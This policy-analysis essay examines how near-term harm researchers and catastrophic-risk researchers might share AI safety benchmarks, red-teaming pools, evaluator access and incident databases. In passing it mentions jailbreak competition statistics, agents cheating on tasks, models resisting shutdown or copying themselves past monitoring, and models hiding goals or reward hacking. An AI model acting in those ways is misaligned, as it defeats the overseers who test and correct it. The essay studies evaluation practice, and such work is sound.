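| XSTest | Whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers safe ones that look similar | 450 |
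| HarmBench | Resistance to jailbreaking | 321 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Refusal of obviously harmful requests | 100 |

Before this, only one of the 24 models, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, had up-to-date results on both BBQ and HarmBench, according to Kaiyom and colleagues' survey of what developers and benchmark designers had published. Three Claude models had results on BBQ but not HarmBench, and two other OpenAI models had results on HarmBench but not BBQ. A buyer who wanted to compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on both would have had to run the tests themselves.

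The suite covers six risks: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Kaiyom and colleagues based these categories on developers' acceptable use policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. These policies are a practical source because companies have already agreed to prevent the uses they prohibit. But they restrict customers, so they are unlikely to cover harms that the company itself causes, such as underpaying the workers who label its data. They are also unlikely to cover the risk that a model will escape human control.

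#### AILuminate

MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, wrote new test items instead of collecting existing ones. Its AILuminate benchmark has about 24,000 prompts in each language, half of them private. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, list 12 hazards:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm
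- intellectual property, privacy and defamation
- hate, sexual content and specialised advice on subjects such as health, law and elections

A working group chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, although most members were researchers and engineers. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that the group included civil society representatives and staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The paper's many authors include someone from SaferAI, which works on risks from advanced AI, and someone from Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian group that studies online abuse and misinformation. The list of hazards reflects this mixture, as it includes privacy and hate as well as weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

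Bias is not on the list. MLCommons says the first version tests only one prompt and one reply at a time, and that testing for bias needs a longer context or repeated interactions. This explanation is only partly convincing, because BBQ measures a form of bias with single questions. The bigger obstacle is that AILuminate marks each reply separately as acceptable or not. If a model recommends a lower salary to a woman than to a man with the same qualifications, both replies may be acceptable on their own, and only a comparison shows the discrimination. MLCommons could test for this by writing matched prompts and scoring the replies in pairs. Ghosh and colleagues plan to address bias in future work.

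Loss of control is also missing, and the benchmark's use of single exchanges better explains this omission. A model can write an alarming reply about avoiding shutdown without being able to avoid it. To find out whether it would resist shutdown, testers need to give it a task, tools and an opportunity, then watch what it does over many steps. A benchmark that assesses the content of chatbot replies cannot easily do this.

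AILuminate therefore leaves out structural discrimination, a central concern of near-term harm researchers, and loss of control, a central concern of catastrophic risk researchers. Both involve patterns that can't be seen in a single reply. The benchmark mostly covers requests for obviously harmful content, which are easier to score and which few people would defend. A working group that decides by consensus will tend to settle on such hazards even if nobody intends to favour them.

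### Combined scores

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index also covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced the index on 1 December, describes a taxonomy of five risk areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. The testing company developed it with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and its other partners are almost all companies. But the index leaves out bias and manipulation because the correct response is "a matter of judgment", and data privacy because so much depends on context. Artificial Analysis plans to add these areas later.

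The three suites give separate categories to different harms:

| Harm | HELM Safety | AILuminate | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination or bias | Yes | No, only hate | No |
| Privacy | No | Yes | No |
| Suicide and self-harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | No | No | No |

A suite marked "no" may still include some relevant items under a broad category such as fraud or non-violent crime. But a buyer who looked only at the newest index would learn nothing about discrimination. Loss of control does appear in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public results from the AI security company Gray Swan. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker covers what Gray Swan calls catastrophic and general risks, and reports each benchmark separately.

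Artificial Analysis does produce a single score. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. Counting harmless requests avoids rewarding a model that refuses everything, but the choice of weight can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 97%. If refusals count twice as much, B scores 92 and A scores 89. If they count nine times as much, A scores 96 and B scores 91. The index therefore still depends on a judgement about the weight, even though it leaves out bias.

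The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, covers both communities' concerns in its *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of experts grades companies instead of models. In the 2025 index (*AI Safety Index*, 2025), seven of the 35 indicators concerned current harms and four existential safety. Anthropic received a C+ for current harms and a D for existential safety. OpenAI received a C− and a D, Google DeepMind a C and a D, and xAI an F for both. The index also gives each company an overall grade, but readers who care about only one of these subjects can ignore it. In the latest edition, from July 2026, no company scored above a C+ overall, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

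### A scorecard for social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), members of the EvalEval Coalition, produced a very different scorecard in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They examined 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored the detail each gave on seven subjects, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for one that readers could fully understand. They also interviewed ten people who worked for developers.

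The table shows average scores for the developers' release reports. The first column of figures is calculated from the study's quarterly results, and the others are the study's own averages for four large companies.

| Subject | All 186 reports | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.72 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
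| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Data and moderation workers | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.51 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.74 |

Reuel and colleagues report a larger contrast between developers, who averaged 0.77, and third parties, who averaged 2.64. The 0.77 presumably includes reports that developers published after release, since the release reports alone average 0.56. Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers found their sources. They included developers' reports whether or not the reports discussed social impact, but found most third-party work by searching for evaluations of it. A paper about bias in language models will naturally contain more detail on bias than a general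 report on a new model. The low scores for developers are still informative, but the study does not show that outsiders in general are more than three times as thorough.

Developers also now disclose less about some subjects. Their average score for environmental impact fell from about 1.7 for models released in 2022 to 0.2 for those released in the first nine months of 2025. The score for bias fell from 0.9 to 0.6, although it recovered in the last quarter studied. One interviewee said bias was not a priority and "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies avoided reporting environmental impact because they did not want to look bad.

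Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they rely on the company to disclose how much its moderators earned. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned data and moderation workers, and no shared harness or benchmark would fill this gap.

Reuel and colleagues looked at reports from the UK AI Security Institute and from METR and Apollo Research, two third-party evaluators that test for dangerous capabilities and scheming, but excluded them because subjects such as biosecurity were outside the study's scope. This was reasonable for a study of social impact, but it means that a company could publish a long report on biological weapons and still score zero. It also shows that the two communities can remain divided even within a project that shares its tools. The coalition's database accepts logs from the institute's harness, but its study of who evaluates AI leaves out the institute's reports.

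The choice of subjects affects which companies look responsible. Anthropic had the highest overall score in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, at 2.67, and Meta had one of the lowest, at 1.10. In the social impact study, Meta's average was more than twice Anthropic's. Six companies appear in both sets of results, and their rankings have a correlation of −0.31, which for so few companies is indistinguishable from no relationship. The comparison is rough because the social impact scores cover several years. Detailed reports on older models raise Meta's average, but its most recent release included little about bias. The study also measured how much companies disclosed, whereas the institute's panel judged their wider practices. Even so, a government that relied on one scorecard could reward a company that scored poorly on the other.

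### Thresholds for action

People still have to decide what to do about a score. AILuminate comes closest to setting a common standard, but most of its grades compare a model with a reference system. "Good" means that a model gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unacceptable replies as the reference system. If the reference system fails on 2% of prompts, a model that fails on 1% to 3% is "Good". These grades help buyers compare products, but they don't show whether any product is safe enough.

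AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit of fewer than 0.1% unacceptable replies. On a test of 12,000 prompts, a model could give 11 unacceptable replies and still qualify, even if all 11 were usable instructions for a biological weapon. AILuminate also grades each hazard separately, so a regulator could set a stricter limit for weapons than for defamation.

Reuel and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help identify models that pose a "systemic risk", whose developers then have extra duties. The Act deals with discrimination largely through rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring. A capable model may therefore attract extra duties before anyone has used it, while an employer's hiring system may attract them even if the model behind it is weak. The same database could hold the evidence for both kinds of duty, but a single threshold would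 not suit both, because the first depends on what a model can do and the second on how people use it.

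## Can they share red-teamers and access to models?

Near-term harm researchers and catastrophic risk researchers compete for people and model access more than for software. Any number of researchers can copy a test harness, but a biologist who spends a week on one red-teaming project can't spend it on another, and companies let only a few outsiders examine an unreleased model. The two groups also have reasons to cooperate, because they need some of the same skills and the same companies can deny both groups access.

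### Who does the red-teaming?

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes two early company exercises that drew on very different people. OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers for an early project and told them to "make the AI behave badly". For the most dangerous subjects, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends subject experts, such as a biologist for tests of weapons risks.

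Each kind of red-teamer notices different failures:

| Red-teamers | What they are good at | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| People from affected communities | Recognising insults, stereotypes and false assumptions about their own group | Failures that take technical knowledge to find |
| Members of the public | Using a model in ways its designers did not expect | Errors in specialist answers |
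| Security specialists | Getting past safeguards and recording how they did it | Harm in a polite answer that breaks no rule |
| Biologists | Judging whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen | Weaknesses outside their subject |

Red-teamers have to make a model fail and then judge how serious the failure is. Skill at making models fail carries over fairly well from one harm to another, as do careful record-keeping and checking that failures can be repeated, but the ability to judge seriousness mostly doesn't. A security specialist might get a model to give a forbidden answer about viruses without knowing whether it is correct, or to tell a joke in Tamil without knowing whether it is insulting.

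A shared red-team pool could therefore use the same generalists to look for failures and different specialists to judge them. Biologists and community members would spend less time on attempts that clearly hadn't exposed a failure. But they would also have to help choose the questions, because a generalist may not think to ask about a harm that is obvious to a specialist. Gillespie and colleagues point to early social media companies, which relied on their own employees to identify harmful content and often underestimated the harms that women and ethnic minorities faced.

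### Public exercises

The best-known public red-teaming exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The organisers included the AI Village, a group of security researchers, and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that Rumman Chowdhury co-founded. In 50-minute sessions, 2,244 people tried to get unwanted output from eight companies' language models. They chose from 21 challenges on subjects such as bias, false information and security. The organisers made the software simple enough for novices and children. Humane Intelligence later released a dataset of more than 17,000 conversations.

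The event had the same volunteers test models for bias and security problems, but not for help with weapons or for loss of control. A 50-minute session may be long enough to draw out a stereotype, but it is far too short to find out whether a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work. Few people in a convention hall could judge the answers.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a narrower exercise with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries, some of them specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology, looked for cultural stereotypes in four language models, using English and regional languages. The organisers published their findings in 2025. The exercise tested only for bias, but catastrophic risk researchers could use a similar group to check whether a model's safeguards work equally well in every language.

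In a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested each application in three ways. Model tests checked whether the application could do what its developers claimed, red-teamers tried to make it fail, and field testers used it as ordinary customers might. Comparing the results can show whether a fault that red-teamers find also affects people who aren't looking for it.

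ARIA's tasks were deliberately harmless. One application had to discuss television series without giving away their endings, another planned meals for people with different dietary needs, and a third gave travel information. The institute published a report on the pilot in 2025. Near-term harm researchers would gain most from the field tests, since they study what happens to users. Catastrophic risk researchers can't let members of the public try to make a weapon, but they could use a harmless stand-in. Withholding the ending of a television series is similar to withholding dangerous information, although success with endings wouldn't prove that a model can keep dangerous information from users.

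#### The Arena

The largest of these exercises is now commercial. Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions in its Arena since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes. In the latest, from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They got past the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once.

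GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, failing in 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. These rates depend on the competitors as well as the models, so they can't be compared directly with results from DEF CON. Even a 0.3% failure rate offers limited reassurance about a catastrophic failure, because 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

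Gray Swan uses attacks from the Arena in its own tests, which cover five "general" risk areas, including bias and data protection, and four catastrophic ones, including biological weapons and loss of control. One pool of competitors can therefore supply material for both communities. The company publishes its charts and the data behind them for anyone to reuse, but it keeps the test items private so that developers can't train models on them. Outsiders can compare the scores but can't check how the judges reached them.

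Like AILuminate, a competition favours failures that a judge can recognise in a single reply. Near-term harm researchers could use the Arena's competitors to look for hateful replies, but would need a different design to find unequal treatment.

Other organisations already reuse the results of such competitions. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 1.8 million attacks on AI agents running on 22 models and used the attacks to build a benchmark. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation describes a similar arrangement in which it worked on competition data with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers.

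### Labour and wellbeing

Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research object that people treat red-teaming as a technical service and pay too little attention to the workers. They compare it with content moderation, in which social media companies outsourced the work of viewing violent and abusive posts to poorly protected contractors. Some moderators developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and a number sued their employers.

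Red-teamers see material similar to what moderators see, and they also have to help create it. They may spend a day imagining what a harasser or a trafficker would ask for. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can cause "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own values. They acknowledge that there is little research on how often this happens to red-teamers, so the comparison with moderators is a better reason to take precautions than a basis for estimating the damage.

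Gillespie and colleagues' second objection is that companies decide what counts as harm with little public discussion, often starting with a guess about the greatest risks and adjusting it as they go. They also say that many red-teaming efforts care more about "ungrounded, existential risks" than about current problems. They give no count to support this, and both the DEF CON and Singapore exercises concentrated on present harms. Still, some red-teamers in a shared pool will probably doubt that catastrophic risk questions deserve their time.

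The 2023 policy brief *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, written by Sorelle Friedler, Ranjit Singh and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society, argues that red-teaming cannot replace other ways of holding companies to account, such as audits and impact assessments.

Organisers have responded with content warnings, breaks, a choice of topics and the right to opt out. Anthropic consulted trust and safety professionals when it designed protections for its crowdworkers. The DEF CON organisers provided therapists, and when nobody used them, took this as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may avoid a therapist because of stigma or because they don't realise they need one. They think contact with other red-teamers may help more, which is an argument for keeping a lasting pool of red-teamers rather than running one-off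 events.

Those precautions would suit red-teamers from either community, but some groups need others as well:

- **Affected communities** need pay and a say in how organisers use their work. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative.
- **Biologists** need rules about what they may write down and share. A working group of biology evaluators described by NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, uses only public information and reviews documents before circulating them.
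- **Security specialists** who work without a contract need protection from the companies they test.
- **Competitors for prizes** need clear terms on pay. If a competition like November's rewarded only successful attacks, about three-quarters of the participants would have worked for nothing.

### A safe harbour for outside researchers

Researchers who test a model without permission may break the company's terms of service, which can forbid automated data collection or attempts to work out how a system functions. Their tests can also look like misuse. A near-term harm researcher could lose their account for sending thousands of hateful messages to compare the replies, as could a catastrophic risk researcher who repeatedly asks about pathogens.

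*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks companies to make two voluntary promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to take legal action against good-faith research that followed established rules for disclosing security flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend the researchers' accounts. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time gave the company sole discretion to decide what counted as good faith. The safe harbours must not allow this, because a company could then withdraw the protection whenever a finding embarrassed it.

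Supporters of the accompanying open letter included Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The proposal suits both communities because it protects a way of working, whatever harm is being studied. But a company that promises not to sue can't bind prosecutors or other companies, and a safe harbour doesn't give anyone access to unreleased models.

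### Flaw reports

Researchers who find a fault may still have nowhere useful to send it. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a standard flaw report and a centre to pass reports on. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, explain how the system would work:

1. The researcher identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names any policy that it violates.
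2. If the flaw concerns the model's answers, the researcher also estimates how often it occurs for relevant prompts.
3. A Disclosure Coordination Center sends the report to everyone who may need to act, including companies whose models have the same flaw.
4. The public learns of it after a delay, which can be longer for sensitive flaws.

The estimate of how often a flaw occurs matters most for bias, and less for a flaw that gives people real help with a weapon. For a weapon-related flaw, the instructions for reproducing it may themselves be dangerous. The same form can work for both kinds of flaw, but the centre would have to handle the reports differently.

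Longpre and Appel also want companies to widen their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. Many cover only security flaws, so they would reward someone who steals a password through a chatbot but not someone who shows that it gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group. Near-term harm researchers would therefore gain more from this change, though it would also help people who find signs of deception.

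The paper's 34 authors come from both communities and from computer security. They include Chowdhury, Alondra Nelson and Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who work on AI's social effects, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies risks from advanced systems. Rebecca Portnoff worked at Thorn, which fights child sexual abuse. Such a broad group could agree on the proposal because it doesn't rank the flaws by priority. The proposed centre would have to rank them once it received more reports than it could handle.

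### The AI Evaluator Forum

The AI Evaluator Forum tries to set common terms for organisations that get deeper access. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The Forum has twelve member organisations (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*), including the standards group Guidelight, METR and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which works on civil rights and privacy. Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, treats CDT as an exception in a group that mostly grew out of AI safety and its donors.

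In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations with a checklist for evaluators to complete. The company that provides a system must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. The standard applies to evaluations of any kind of harm. METR has used it for a report on risks from the most advanced models, and Transluce has used it for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health.

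Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in AEF-1. The checklist covers staff who work for the company or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but not those who recently left or are discussing a job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In one METR assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, yet the answer on simultaneous employment was correctly "No". METR evidently disclosed the talks anyway, since Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosure statement, but other evaluation organizations might not disclose such talks.

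These gaps are easy to fix. AEF-1 could cover the past four years and pending job offers. An evaluator's fear of losing future access over a critical report would be harder to deal with, and Bak-Coleman says the standard cannot address it. Both communities face this problem whenever a company can choose its testers.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) goes further than AEF-1. It covers embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to that of senior employees. The signatories want these evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliation and the right to publish, subject only to time-limited redactions for reasons such as security and privacy. They also want each company to have several evaluation organisations working inside it, covering different risks.

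The signatories include Joy Buolamwini, who audited face-analysis programs for bias, and Chowdhury, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo, who warn of catastrophe. Hinton had played down the concerns of Gebru and other critics in 2023. At least four people, including Chowdhury and Anderljung, signed the letter and helped write *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The signatures show that people who disagree about the dangers can support the same access terms, but not that companies will give both communities access.

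### Who gets in?

So far, most of the embedded evaluators work on risks from advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, and named SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. These assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce also studies harms to users, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it will spend its six weeks on site on OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

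Even these evaluators may get less than the companies promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). A short delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for evidence of discrimination, since applicants could protect themselves if they knew about it.

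Fortune (2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice requires free access for external evaluators when a model could pose systemic risks. This rule also favors catastrophic risk researchers, because it gives them a clearer claim to a powerful model than it gives someone who wants to study a weaker model in a benefits office.

Some forms of access help both communities, while others mainly help one:

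| Access | Near-term harm researchers | Catastrophic risk researchers |
|---|---|---|
| A safe harbour and a research account | Can send enough matched prompts to measure small gaps between groups | Can test safeguards without losing the account |
| A fixed copy of each model version | Can repeat an audit after a complaint | Can check a surprising result |
| An unreleased model without its usual refusals | Limited use, because customers will meet a different version | Essential for finding out what the model is capable of |
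| Internal safety tests and the staff who run them | Some use, if the tests cover bias or privacy | Essential for judging claims about deception and control |
| Records of what happened to users | Essential for measuring harm after deployment | Useful for finding real attempts at misuse |

The September letter asks for most of the third and fourth kinds, but it allows companies to withhold sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This exception protects privacy, but it limits near-term harm researchers more than catastrophic risk researchers, because much of their evidence concerns those people. Companies could reduce this problem by letting evaluators run approved calculations on the records without seeing individual names.

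In other cases the AI company doesn't have the evidence. An employer knows which applicants it rejected, and a benefits office knows whose payments it stopped. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. Miranda Bogen, one of the three people who wrote the paper, signed the Forum's letter three days later. Near-term harm researchers can reasonably support embedded evaluation while demanding access to the organisations that use AI.

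Research accounts and fixed model versions would cost companies much less than hosting outsiders in their offices, and many small groups could use them at once. On-site places will remain scarce, and who gets them will depend largely on which risks a company chooses to focus on. Anthropic says it is in early talks with Hugging Face, one of the hosts of the EvalEval Coalition. If those talks succeed, Hugging Face, which has long studied AI's social effects, could work inside Anthropic alongside METR.

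## Can they share incident records and test data?

Researchers without inside access to an AI company can still study incidents in which its products harmed people. Courts, regulators and journalists describe many of these incidents, and anyone can collect the descriptions. Test data are harder to share. Some test items are dangerous or illegal to publish, some contain personal information, and others stop being useful once developers train a model on them.

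### How two databases define an incident

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of news stories, court filings and other reports about harm from AI. By September 2024 it held more than 750 incidents, from accidents with self-driving vehicles to algorithmic discrimination, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated", meaning that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the system. The guide classifies a possible harm as an "issue" if it hasn't occurred yet or nobody has detected it.

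A near harm counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Editors should record an incident if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, uses different definitions, which *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out. An "incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human, labour or intellectual property rights; or damage to property, communities or the environment. A "hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

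The table applies both sets of definitions to the same events:

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring program rejects qualified women | Incident | Incident |
| A bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| A robot's own safety system stops a dangerous movement | Usually not an incident | Possibly a hazard |
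| A model gives weapons instructions in a laboratory test | At most an issue | Possibly a hazard |

A researcher who combined the two collections and counted the incidents would therefore include near misses from only one of them.

The OECD framework is also a reporting form, and people from both communities contributed to it. Perset and colleagues thank experts from the Future of Life Institute and the World Privacy Forum, among others, and trade union advisers also commented. The team found 88 possible questions in four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database. They kept 29, choosing those that appeared in at least three of the systems and a few others that supplied essential details. Only seven are mandatory, so that anyone can file a report.

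### One event, two readings

In one incident in the AI Incident Database, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case, Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained AI-generated legal errors. Editors label such records with the names involved and with general categories, such as "law firms", "courts" and "parties to legal proceedings".

A near-term harm researcher would want to know who the mistake harmed. The court and the other parties may have spent time on baseless arguments. The researcher could use the general categories to find similar cases and check whether such errors harm tenants or asylum seekers, who often can't afford a second lawyer, more than they harm companies. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* describes a classification scheme for the database that includes a question on whether the harm fell unevenly and on what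 basis. Two people classify each incident independently.

A catastrophic risk researcher would be more interested in how the errors got past the firm's lawyers. Many plans for controlling advanced AI depend on people checking its work, often under time pressure, and an emergency motion is a small example of that. The researcher would ask how many lawyers read the motion, what they checked and who eventually noticed the errors. The errors are not evidence that the model meant to deceive anyone.

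Both researchers would find few of these answers in the record. Its description should be only about 500 characters long, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess which company built an undisclosed tool. The researchers would have to read the attached reports, and even there they might not find the prompt or the firm's checks. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which aims to cover both rights and safety, treats the choice of who submits reports as one of seven basic design decisions. That choice matters here because only the firm knows how its review failed, even if a journalist can describe the damage.

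### What incident counts measure

Incident records are good evidence that a kind of harm occurs and can suggest what to test for, but they are poor evidence of how often it occurs. Suppose chatbot A has 100 million users and 40 recorded incidents, while chatbot B has 5 million users and 10 recorded incidents. A has more incidents, but B's rate is five times as high, at 2 per million users compared with 0.4. Even this comparison assumes that people are equally likely to report an incident with either chatbot.

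Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and events that English-language media cover. Harms inside private organisations or in routine administration are easier to miss. The database also classifies a statistical disparity as an "issue", not an incident, until someone identifies the events behind it. An audit could therefore show that a benefits program disadvantages an ethnic group without adding to the incident count.

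For events that have never happened, the count is zero, and a zero is weak evidence. If ten years pass without an AI catastrophe, the calculation that gave an upper bound for dangerous failures in 3,000 conversations gives one for the yearly chance of catastrophe:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26, or 26% a year

It would take about 300 quiet years to bring this bound down to 1%. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same each year, although AI systems are changing quickly.

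The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Aviation investigators have had many crashes to learn from, and they know how many flights landed safely. Catastrophic risk researchers have neither kind of data, but they can look for smaller events that resemble one step towards a catastrophe, such as an AI agent deleting files without permission or an attacker tricking a support chatbot into handing over an account.

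The database's rules exclude some of the events most relevant to catastrophic risk researchers. If a company's monitoring software stops an agent from copying itself to another computer, editors would usually not record an incident, because a built-in safeguard worked. Failures confined to laboratory tests don't count either. These exclusions make sense for an archive of harm, but catastrophic risk researchers need a second source for these cases, such as the flaw reports that Longpre and Appel propose.

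### A common list of risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository draws on published lists of what might go wrong, so it can include disasters that have never happened. These lists often use one word for different problems, or different words for the same problem. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 of these lists and classified each risk by its cause and its effect. The effects fall into seven areas, which cover topics such as discrimination, privacy, misinformation and weapons.

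The repository's 1,725 risks probably include duplicates, since many of its lists overlap. Its December 2025 update added nine lists and about 200 categories (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

Both communities have good reason to use the repository because no single list of risks is complete. An early finding reported by MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, was that even the most thorough list missed about 30% of the risks that appeared across all the lists. The Future of Life Institute was among the repository's partners.

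The classification by cause asks whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Three invented entries show how it might work:

| Risk | Who or what causes it | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring program rejects more women than men | AI system | Unintentional | After deployment |
| A terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
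| A model in training hides its goals from testers | AI system | Intentional | Before deployment |

Researchers would disagree about some of these answers. Gebru and colleagues hold that the people who build a system are responsible, so they might say that humans cause the discrimination in the hiring example. Critics of research on scheming might deny that a model can intend anything. The two communities could use the same categories of effect and still disagree about the cause.

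With a common list of risks, researchers can check whether two papers discuss the same risk or whether a set of benchmarks omits one. MIT researchers and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have also used such categories to map more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

The list doesn't show how likely or how serious each risk is. The number of entries about a risk reflects how often people have written about it, which may depend on fashion. When the repository was new, Kobie reported in *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* that outside experts would rank the risks later. A single ranking would bring back the dispute over priorities. If the experts come from both communities, publishing each group's ranking separately would be more informative.

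### Test data that researchers can't publish

Researchers withhold test data for several reasons, and some of these reasons last longer than others:

| Material | Who mainly needs it | Why they withhold it | When they could publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related questions, answers and attacks | Catastrophic risk researchers | It could help someone cause mass harm | Perhaps never |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | Near-term harm researchers | Making or possessing it is a crime, and it can harm real children | Never |
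| Records about identifiable people | Near-term harm researchers | Privacy laws restrict sharing, and publication could expose people | After removing anything that identifies them, if possible |
| Ordinary test items, such as questions about stereotypes | Both | Developers might train models on them | Once new items have replaced them |

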